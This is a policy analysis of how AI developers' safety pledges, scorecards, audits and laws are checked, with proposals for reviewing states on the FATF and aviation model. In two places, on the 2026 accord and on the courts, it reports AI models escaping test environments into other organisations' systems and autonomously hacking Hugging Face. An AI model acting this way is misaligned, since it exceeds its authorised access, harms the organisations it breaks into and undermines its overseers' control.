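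A severe panel would lower everyone's grades but not necessarily change their order. Four companies appear in both scorecards. Wang and colleagues, who used a different method, ranked them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the index differs only in putting Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. The order therefore seems more trustworthy than the grades. There is no agreed measure of how much safety is enough, so whether Anthropic deserves a C+ or a B depends largely on what the reviewers expect.

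The French developer Mistral, which came last, had a more specific objection. It told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights openly, because customers who run an open model can build in their own safety controls. This is partly fair. One indicator measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. Safety benchmarks that test a bare model also miss any controls that a customer adds later. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that another tracker, which covers how models behave as autonomous agents, also found open models doing worst. Mistral could make the same complaint about that tracker if the models were tested without such controls.

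But openness does not explain most of Mistral's score. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also release open models, and all three scored higher. Mistral and Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu, both promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but neither had one in June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. Meta's framework has rules for open releases, so a company can have both open models and a framework.

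### The retreat from pledges to pause

The panel's most serious finding in 2026 was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the companies with the best grades, had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards in response to risks that other developers' systems already create. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developers', and not increase the overall risk of severe harm. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do alone from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic may also justify going ahead with a model partly by comparing its risks with those of competitors' models. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision,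 the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. The reviewers said that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had also backslid, but they gave fewer details.

The reason in OpenAI's and Anthropic's texts is competition. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a company that stops alone prevents little harm and loses customers. This reasoning is coherent, and Downs and colleagues would expect it from a party to a deep agreement with no enforcement. But each company can apply it to all the others. The reviewers complained that under such terms no developer has to apply its rules strictly unless its competitors do, which encourages a race to the bottom.

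In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But all three positions depend on the main developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms everyone can verify. The institute's report notes that nobody has defined what would trigger such a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

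The Seoul commitments make no exception for what rivals do. A company that cannot keep a model's risks below its thresholds is supposed not to deploy it. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can stay within the letter of the pledge by moving them. Reviewers described what had happened as a "moving goalpost."

The overall grades barely reflected the retreat. Anthropic kept its C+ in 2026 and still had the best grade for safety frameworks, a B−, partly because the reviewers found its policy the most detailed. The company had also added a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its own procedures. OpenAI's grade rose in both editions published in 2025, after it had adopted the clause about competitors. Because reviewers average 37 indicators into one letter, a company can make up for a weaker promise on the most important point with better paperwork on several others.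 A scorecard meant to hold companies to their promises would work better if it reported each broken promise separately, as the Global Forum's examiners do with each recommendation on tax transparency.

### Whether the scores changed conduct

If the scores put pressure on companies, new or better policies should follow soon after bad grades. xAI and Meta are possible examples. xAI got a D in July 2025 and updated its safety framework on 20 August. Meta got a D in December 2025, published a new framework the following April and rose to a D+. The reviewers credited Meta's new framework for describing its risks in more detail.

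Legal duties are a better explanation, at least for Meta. The institute itself connects the fuller frameworks with approaching deadlines under American state laws and European rules. Meta's framework lets staff report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. California's law on frontier AI uses the same phrase, so Meta's lawyers had evidently consulted the statute. Meta had also changed its AI leadership, and the reviewers noticed a different attitude to risk afterwards. Anthropic's outside review looks like a response to the reviewers' demands for independent audits, but an Illinois law also requires an annual audit.

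The index seems to have achieved little among companies under less legal pressure to publish a framework, which provide a cleaner test of its effect. The institute has graded Z.ai in all four editions and DeepSeek in three, and neither has published a safety framework. Both operate in China, where companies tend to follow government standards rather than publish their own policies, so the comparison with American firms is not quite fair. The reviewers also repeated a complaint from earlier editions that companies with frameworks seldom set numerical thresholds. Most companies have still not taken this advice, although it is specific and public.

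Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He also pointed out that more than half of them had answered it, after showing little or no interest at first. Tegmark talks to people inside these companies and may well be right, but he has an obvious stake in the claim and gave no example of a decision the survey had changed.

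Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey in 2026 and took the first five places. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer and took the last four. It was the first time xAI had failed to answer since the first edition. A company earns credit for answering and can also earn points for practices it has not made public, so silence directly lowers its score. But companies that take safety seriously are probably also more willing to answer, so an outsider can't tell from the survey whether a silent company has bad practices or just doesn't want to discuss them. The grades do at least penalise silence, whereas the reporting rules of the Convention on Nuclear Safety favour countries that never invite a mission.

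A scorecard could also work indirectly, by giving campaigners and legislators something to use. Wang and colleagues cite some evidence for this from another field, in research on a 2018 index that ranked internet and telephone companies on their respect for users' rights. The researcher interviewed 11 companies and 14 campaign groups and concluded that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy information. The AI Safety Index gets plenty of press coverage, so it may have its effect through lawmakers rather than by embarrassing company leaders. If so, researchers would need to look for its influence on the laws themselves, because a study of company policies before and after each edition would wrongly attribute that effect to the laws alone.

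### What companies do with specific findings

Companies' responses to faults found in particular models are a fairer test of outside scrutiny than their responses to letter grades for governance. A specific fault gives a company a much clearer idea of what to fix. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and specialist organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse results that might point to a safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk.

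The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of the 179 findings (86 per cent). The other 25 led to one, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

The test was strict, because the company had to document its response and explicitly attribute it to the finding. A developer that quietly fixed the fault would count as having done nothing, so the figure probably overstates how often companies ignored the evaluators. Companies often have reasons to stay quiet, since a detailed account of a fix can help people get around it. But outsiders, like the Americans who could not see INPO's grades, then have to take insiders' word for whether the system works. The IAEA's reviewers went back to Britain to check whether it had followed their advice, but AI evaluators usually have no right to return.

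Governments also did little with the findings. The Belfer Center study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. Casper and his colleagues conclude that AI needs formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up, like those for food, medicines and transport.

Governments can act quickly. Within days of Anthropic's public release of its model Fable 5 in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it. But the order was based on export controls and national security, not on whether Anthropic had kept its promises.

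## Official AI reporting and audit pledges

Scorecards such as the AI Safety Index mostly depend on what companies choose to disclose. Governments can ask for more, and in recent years they have persuaded developers to fill in a common questionnaire and promise to hire outside auditors. A company may find it harder to ignore the G7 or the White House than a campaign group's letter grade. But an official pledge can only make a company keep its word if somebody checks the company, outsiders learn the result, and failure has consequences.

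### The Hiroshima questionnaire

In October 2023 the G7, a group of rich democracies then chaired by Japan, published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its 11 actions overlap considerably with the commitments companies had made at the White House that July. Under the code, developers should test for risks and reduce them before release, watch for misuse afterwards, report what their systems can and can't do, share information about incidents, and publish their risk policies. They should also invest in security, label AI-made content, fund safety research, work on problems such as climate change, help to write technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

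The G7 initially had no way to find out whether anyone followed the code. In 2024 it asked the OECD to develop ways of monitoring companies that chose to adopt the code, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Since February 2025, companies have been able to answer a standard set of questions based on the code's 11 actions, and the OECD publishes their answers online. This is much lighter than the OECD's monitoring of bribery laws, in which it sends examiners abroad to check how countries enforce them.

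The OECD does not inspect or grade the companies. A company's name on the website means that it sent in a report, not that the OECD endorses its practices. A well-written report could therefore make a developer with poor safeguards look as careful as one with good safeguards.

Nineteen organisations had reported by April 2025, and the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among them, but Meta, xAI and Amazon were not. The list also includes a school, Fayston Preparatory School. The first round eventually produced 25 reports, which the OECD analysed later that year in *How are AI developers managing risks?*

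According to *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, some participants said that filling in the questionnaire had built up skills and improved coordination inside their organisations. Delegates to the OECD's bribery reviews told Jongen that their own questionnaire had similar benefits, so these benefits probably do not depend on anyone checking the answers. But the organisations that filled in the AI questionnaire volunteered, and a company that does not want to examine its own practices can decline to take part.

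The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of its reporting framework on 28 May, with a simpler form for small firms and separate questions for companies that build models, build applications or only use them. More than 50 organisations pledged to report, and the OECD asked for reports by 1 September to be included in its next analysis. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among them. Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI were not on the list. Google and Anthropic had both reported in 2025, and they may have reported again since, because the OECD accepts reports all year.

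The scheme thus grew without covering more of the companies that matter most for severe risks. The AI Safety Index grades five American developers. Three of them were among the first 19 to report, but only OpenAI had pledged a new report by the end of May 2026. Many of the others on the list were small firms, and it also included the Paris transport operator RATP and the online fashion retailer Zalando. The small firms' reports may be useful to similar firms, but the number of participants is a poor measure of how many frontier developers report.

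Reports can also go out of date, because the OECD invites organisations to update them every year but does not require it. Its announcement of version 2.0 gives the number of pledges but mentions no updated reports. A report from April 2025 would describe Anthropic as it was a year before the company rewrote its safety policy, so a reader who relied on it could believe that the old promises still stood.

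The OECD would struggle to name and shame a company for not reporting under the Hiroshima code, because the code has no list of companies that must report and so no company is formally late. The Seoul pledge had a list of signatories, so outsiders could count the companies that missed its deadline. The G7 governments could make this possible for the Hiroshima code without a treaty by naming the developers they expect to report and publishing each year which of them had reported and when.

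### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term Trump now uses for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links the accord to a run of incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got from a test environment onto the internet and into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

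*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the accord at a state dinner and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing meeting but did not sign. Company participation is patchy across the Hiroshima reports and the accord. OpenAI is the only company that was among the first 19 to report, pledged a version 2.0 report and signed the accord.

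The text fits on one page, most of which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces. Each company agrees to set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. The controls should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
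2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards. Those meetings could become peer review if the companies began assessing one another, but the accord does not commit them to that.

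The third layer matters most to outsiders, but its wording is narrow. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. An auditor could honestly pass a company whose controls worked as designed but caught too little. The nuclear operators' own reviews had the same limitation before the Fukushima accident.

The companies wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. But the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the accord does not oblige anyone to publish the findings. INPO keeps its nuclear plant inspections confidential but still shares every plant's grade with the chief executives of rival companies, whereas under the accord an AI company's rivals would learn no more than the public.

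Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company faces no stated consequences for ignoring it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). He also talked of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. In October a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force started work under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It told the companies to report incidents and gave a vague warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

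### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies and the White House published a list of commitments. The table gives these commitments as Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026) quotes them from the White House statement, and notes the main points the statement leaves open.

| Deadline | Commitment | Left open |
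|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size and its power to stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor may see, when it must finish, and who gets its report |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | When all the controls must be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Who decides what counts as the minimum |
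| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether the company publishes the result |

Outsiders will be able to check very little of this. A company can show compliance on paper by naming the auditor it has hired. After that, outsiders will have nothing to check progress against, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

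The dates also leave little time for an audit before the first board review. If a company hires its auditor on December 31, the board committee should meet within 31 days, and the minimum standards may come into force on the day of that meeting. Even INPO, with decades of practice, takes more than a month to review a single nuclear plant. The first board reviews will therefore probably rest on the company's account of its own controls and, at most, an auditor's first impressions. They could still be worthwhile, since directors who have asked about safety once may ask again, but a clean result in January would not mean the company had passed an audit.

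Press reports disagree about how firm the dates are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the dates as binding, but Stan calls the pledges voluntary. Stan's description seems more accurate, because LaCasse adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. For the board review, the companies promised only to aim for the date.

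### A pledge with no reviewer, and a review with no public text

The Dumfries House Principles, which companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed in December 2026, come with no review. King Charles III had invited them and others to talks at Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts conferences on British-American relations, drafted the text. The ten principles include building AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keeping humans in control of it. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. A reviewer would need to turn each one into a test that a company could visibly fail, as Wang and colleagues did with the 2023 White House commitments.

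In August 2026 the Trump administration finished a voluntary framework for the most capable AI models and declined to make it public, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the framework covers how the government will vet models before release, and that only a select group of companies will know the details. The public can't judge what passing a review means without knowing the standard, though there may be good reasons to keep particular tests secret. For example, a description of how to check a model for hacking skills could help hackers.

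### The case for voluntary audits

Supporters of voluntary audits can argue that they are faster to set up and change than laws. The six companies agreed to have auditors in place about three months after signing. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes Congress as stuck and quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that progress in AI had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on the technology. A law that takes two years to pass may regulate models that nobody uses any more, while a company can change its contract with an auditor in a week.

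The other argument for voluntary pledges is that AI companies have the expertise. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for an outsider to get into such complex models. He has a vested interest in leaving the companies alone, but people who favour regulation also accept that the companies know the most. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, says that AI firms hold much of the relevant technical expertise and that acting too early could lock in rules that do not work. Audits that a company has agreed to might also go deeper than a scorecard, whose graders have no inside access.

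Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord in many ways a positive step but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. The signatories disagree about how much it settles. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the job as done.

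The speed argument is strong, and it would be unreasonable to reject audits in 2027 because a good law might arrive in 2029. The argument that audits will teach governments what to regulate is weaker for this accord, because governments can learn only from findings they receive. If the auditors' reports go only to the boards, Congress may know no more after a year of audits than it does now.

### The trouble with hiring one's own auditor

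Under the accord, each company picks its own auditor and presumably pays the bill. Even without lying, the auditor may distort the result by accepting a narrower scope, describing a serious fault as a point for improvement, or giving the company a few more months before calling something a failure, because a stricter firm might not get next year's contract. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that some outside evaluators already depend on developers for money. INPO also depends on money from its industry, but all the nuclear companies fund it together, so none of them can replace it with a more lenient inspector. The six signatories could copy this by paying into a common fund and letting somebody else assign the auditors.

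The supply of qualified people is another weakness. One writer of the Carnegie report has since moved to Anthropic, another to the California Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and companies benefit from hiring people who understand regulation. But an auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient with it, even if the developer is not paying for the audit.

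Auditors may also lack good methods. Krywko writes in the Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the techniques for evaluating them. Financial auditors can compare a company's books with accounting rules that change slowly, but an AI auditor might finish testing a model just as the company replaces it. An audit of the company's procedures would therefore need to remain valid longer than an audit of any particular model.

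The most basic objection is the lack of a sanction. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants agreed ways of measuring safety, a channel for telling outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the faults. Otherwise, she warns, audits could become "a checkbox exercise". The Belfer Center's figures show that companies rarely respond in public to outside findings, which supports her view. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, goes further, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies will reduce the risks.

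### Laws and bodies that could stand behind the pledges

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in September 2025, is the most developed legal backstop. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Each company decides what goes into its framework, but breaking it risks more than the company's reputation, because the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Singer and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify". New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

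The penalty is small compared with the money at stake. A company that expected a new model to bring in $10 million a day would earn back $1 million in less than three hours. Downs and colleagues would predict that such a fine can sustain promises that take little effort to keep, such as publishing a document, but will not persuade a company to hold back a profitable product. A company can also avoid the fine by changing its framework before violating it, if it publishes the new version with its reasons. SB 53 would have done little to stop the retreat from pledges to pause, though it should make any future retreat easier to see.

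Verification is also unfinished. In November 2026, more than a year after the law passed, Singer and colleagues still saw open questions about which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. They think California needs more evaluators and better information about serious incidents. Until it has them, the state will mostly have to trust the companies.

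The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require AI developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. OpenAI supports the bill, and Amodei has separately proposed giving such evaluators "employee-like access". The engineers who worked alongside the shifts at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant are a good precedent, but they got results only by going to the regulator. Embedded AI evaluators would need a similar body to report problems to.

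In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbroking firms. By mid-September leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht cites. A shared body would avoid the problem of each company choosing its own auditor. But FINRA works because the law requires nearly every firm that sells shares to the public to join, and because it can fine its members or bar them from the industry. An AI body that companies could leave at will would have much less power over them, and developers that never joined could undercut the rest.

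Elon Musk suggested in September that the leading companies, including three or four from China, test one another's models before release. Of all these ideas, this is the closest to peer review in the strict sense. Rivals have a strong incentive to find faults that a paid auditor might overlook. They also have an incentive to exaggerate those faults, delay a competitor's release and learn its secrets, so a neutral referee would probably need to run the tests and settle disputes.

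Courts may act before any of these bodies exists. OpenAI faces a class action after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the plaintiffs argue that it is no defence that the models acted autonomously. The US government could also use export controls again to take a model off the market, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026. A company can face lawsuits or export controls without having broken a pledge, but the risk of either gives boards a reason to want an auditor who finds problems early.

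The accord's signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. The new Congress, which Democrats will control, meets in January 2027, and the companies' last deadlines fall on January 31. A committee could then call the six companies to a public hearing and ask each one who its auditor is, what it has let the auditor see and whether the board has met.

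## Proposals to review and list states on AI

A congressional committee can summon the companies that signed the White House accord, but nobody can summon a government to ask whether it has kept its own promises about AI. Most of those government promises are also too vague to check.

### What governments have promised

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to study the risks of the most advanced AI together and to build "risk-based policies" at home. Each government decides what its policies contain, so it is hard to see how one could fail to comply. Ministers made a more testable promise in Seoul in May 2024, when 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. They aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit,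 in Paris. The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain did not sign it. No organisation was responsible for reporting that governments had missed their target.

In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration that deals mostly with access to AI and its economic benefits. That was about three times as many countries as at Bletchley, but they promised less about safety.

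The widest forum is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Participants agreed on little. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the joint statement of China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The Dialogue does not review states, and the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

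Officials with the technical skills for peer review already work together in a network of government AI safety institutes, which ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, launched in November 2024. The members run joint tests to check whether different teams get the same results from the same model. In December 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They compare test methods but do not review each other's governments. A later review of states would need those methods, because reviewers must be able to measure a danger reliably to judge whether a state has it under control.

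Some researchers already grade states unofficially. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts them into tiers from S down to C on several topics. For AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, a state needs only some agent-specific policy to reach tier B, so written policy alone is enough. Tier S requires rules on permissions, oversight and traceability, along with regulatory action.

### Certificates for countries

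In 2023, Ho and colleagues proposed a new international body for advanced AI and described several ways it could monitor states. In the mildest, states would report on themselves, as they do on climate policy under the Paris Agreement. The body could also check whether a state has adopted the agreed rules and sometimes whether it enforces them, as the FATF does. The most intrusive would involve inspections of large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as the monitoring becomes more intrusive.

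Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) describe the FATF-like version in detail in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies. In their example, a country would have to license the training and release of models above a certain threshold of training compute, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed developers and report customers training frontier models. Assessors would check the country's laws and its ability to enforce them.

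Countries without a certificate would lose trade. Certified countries would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries chips and models. Trager and colleagues suggest the option of making these bans a condition of certification. If a country then lost its certificate, the bans already written into other certified countries' laws would apply to it automatically. A government that wanted to spare it would have to change its own law and risk its own certificate. Under most treaties, by contrast, governments need the political will to punish a violator. Trager and colleagues cite research from 2022 which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have the intended effects.

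Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, proposes building on the G7, which founded the FATF. The FATF later took in countries such as China and set up regional bodies, and Shankar thinks the G7's Hiroshima process, now a company questionnaire, could grow in the same way. National AI safety institutes could play the part of the offices that collect reports of suspicious payments. But he doubts that listing would transfer easily to AI, because governments would need to agree on AI policy and data protection before they could limit a country's access to models or cloud computing.

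In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler argues that governments should accept the US-led standards body that Hassabis raised at the G7 summit in June 2026, provided its standards are enforceable. His model is the FATF, and he says that failing to comply with it meant blacklisting in the financial markets. That overstates the FATF's power, since most countries with poor grades never reach the black list.

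*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises a narrower idea from Heim and others. Governments would agree on common rules for overseeing computing power and review one another's compliance, without a formal treaty. The rules could include customer checks by cloud providers, similar to those banks already carry out.

Most detailed plans for AI treaties use neither peer review nor public lists of states. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals aimed at catastrophic risks. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations, and three include export controls on AI chips. None of the measures they catalogue is a peer review or a published list of states. This is partly because they left out proposals that only discuss institutions.

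Inspectors and peer reviewers would also detect different problems. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 advanced chips, but may miss smaller ones. Trager and colleagues' licensing rule would start at about a tenth of that size, so their assessors would depend on the country's own register. These assessors could check whether a government regulates the data centres it knows about, but not whether it has hidden one.

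### How aviation does it

Trager and colleagues borrow much of their design from civil aviation, where one organisation audits and others punish. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited 187 states since 1999. Its auditors work through a standard set of questions on eight areas, such as pilot licensing and accident investigation. Each question belongs to one of eight "critical elements", which range from having an aviation law to fixing known safety problems. Every unsatisfactory answer produces a finding and lowers the state's score.

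ICAO cannot ground planes. According to its *Safety audit results*, when ICAO finds a "significant safety concern", meaning a state's oversight is too weak to ensure that its airlines or airports meet the standards, it shares the technical details with all its members so that they can act. The United States and the EU decide for themselves how to respond.

| | Who gets the judgment | What the public sees | Consequence |
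|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO audit | The state | A score in each area | None from ICAO itself |
| US rating | The state's aviation authority | Category 1 (meets ICAO standards) or Category 2 (does not) | Under Category 2, airlines keep their existing US routes but cannot add new ones |
| EU air safety list | Airlines, sometimes every airline that a state oversees | The names of the airlines | A ban or limits on flights to the EU |

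The American penalty is mild, but governments have acted to remove it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded Malaysia in 2019, after the country had held Category 1 since 2003. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the weaknesses could include technical expertise, record keeping and inspections. Malaysia regained the rating in 2022. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety News* (2023), Mexico lost Category 1 in 2021 and regained it in September 2023. It had amended its aviation law a few months earlier. Thailand took almost ten years to regain the rating. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007 and lifted the last bans in 2018.

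These recoveries suggest that the penalty matters, but the FAA's choice of cases favours success. It assesses countries whose airlines fly to the United States or have applied to. Those airlines want American routes and can press their governments for reform. A state with no such airline loses nothing from a Category 2 rating and may never get one.

ICAO's own figures are less encouraging. Its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives an average score of 68.67 per cent for the 2022 to 2024 audits. States did worst at resolving known safety issues (57.14 per cent), followed by continuing surveillance and keeping qualified staff. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* reports a global average of 69 per cent in 2025, with the same three weaknesses. States find it easier to write rules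 than to carry them out, as they do with money laundering and bribery.

Some states have improved a great deal. Nigeria's ICAO score rose from 70.12 per cent in 2023 to 91.45 per cent in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. However, the new score came from a validation mission, in which ICAO checks a state's evidence that it has corrected earlier findings. These missions work well for confirming corrections but are not designed to detect what has got worse since the audit.

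States can also delay audits, as Japan's nuclear regulator did before the Fukushima accident. ICAO's audit programme carried out almost 100 activities from 2022 to 2024 and postponed ten at states' request. In 2025 it carried out 20 and recorded seven postponements, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), though the two counts may not be directly comparable. Serkan Simitcioglu, ICAO's new deputy director for monitoring, wants to explore a time limit on audit results, since an old score can otherwise stand for years.

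### Who would act as the bank

Governments take the FATF's lists seriously because they believe banks will react to them, and they take aviation ratings seriously because countries with large markets control access to their own airports. An AI list would need the backing of someone with similar leverage.

A few governments could cut a listed country off from new advanced chips, because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of those chips. But chips the country had already bought would keep working. Cloud providers can close an account on any day, so the home governments of the main cloud companies have more leverage over countries that rent computing power than over countries that own their chips.

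Large markets could refuse imports, as Trager and colleagues suggest. But a customs officer can't see whether engineers used an uncertified model to design a pump, whereas an airport can see which airline is landing. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export rules would need to change. A ban on selling uncertified models directly would be easier to enforce than a ban on all products made using them. Insurers seem the weakest candidates, because AI developers have no counterpart to the mutual insurer that American nuclear plants rely on.

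The American export controls on Anthropic showed how quickly a supplier state can act. The order of 12 June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic responded by cutting off all its customers. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later.

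No country had failed a review before losing access, so none could regain it by reforming. A cut-off of this kind mainly pushes governments to find another supplier. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) describes other countries' growing frustration and their ambitions to have their own AI, and participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that several firms were turning to Chinese models. American models are easier to replace than dollar accounts, which have few good substitutes, because governments can turn to Chinese models, though these may be less capable.

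### Listing two invented countries

Arlen is an invented country, and the figures here are also invented. It has no large data centres, and its firms and ministries rent $200 million of AI services a year from foreign cloud companies. Reviewers find that it has no licensing law and nobody able to enforce one. If they list it, the cloud companies will check its customers by hand and charge 10 per cent more, which would add $20 million a year. A small regulator would cost Arlen $5 million a year. Reform is therefore worth the cost if Arlen thinks the chance of being listed and charged more is above one in four (5 ÷ 20).

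Borea has two of the world's leading developers and sells $20 billion of AI services a year to the countries that run the list. Reviewers find that its law lets developers change their safety thresholds whenever a rival catches up. A stricter law would delay new models and cost the developers $5 billion a year. If Borea cares only about that money, reform pays only if Borea sees more than a one-in-four chance of losing the $20 billion if it keeps the current law.

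The sums are at least a hundred times larger for Borea, but the same odds of the threat being carried out would persuade either country. Arlen should take the threat seriously because the cloud companies would hardly notice losing some of its business. The threat is less believable against Borea, because the countries that buy from it would lose models their own companies use every day, and Borea could retaliate by withholding the next ones. If the reviewing body also decides by consensus, Borea can block its own listing.

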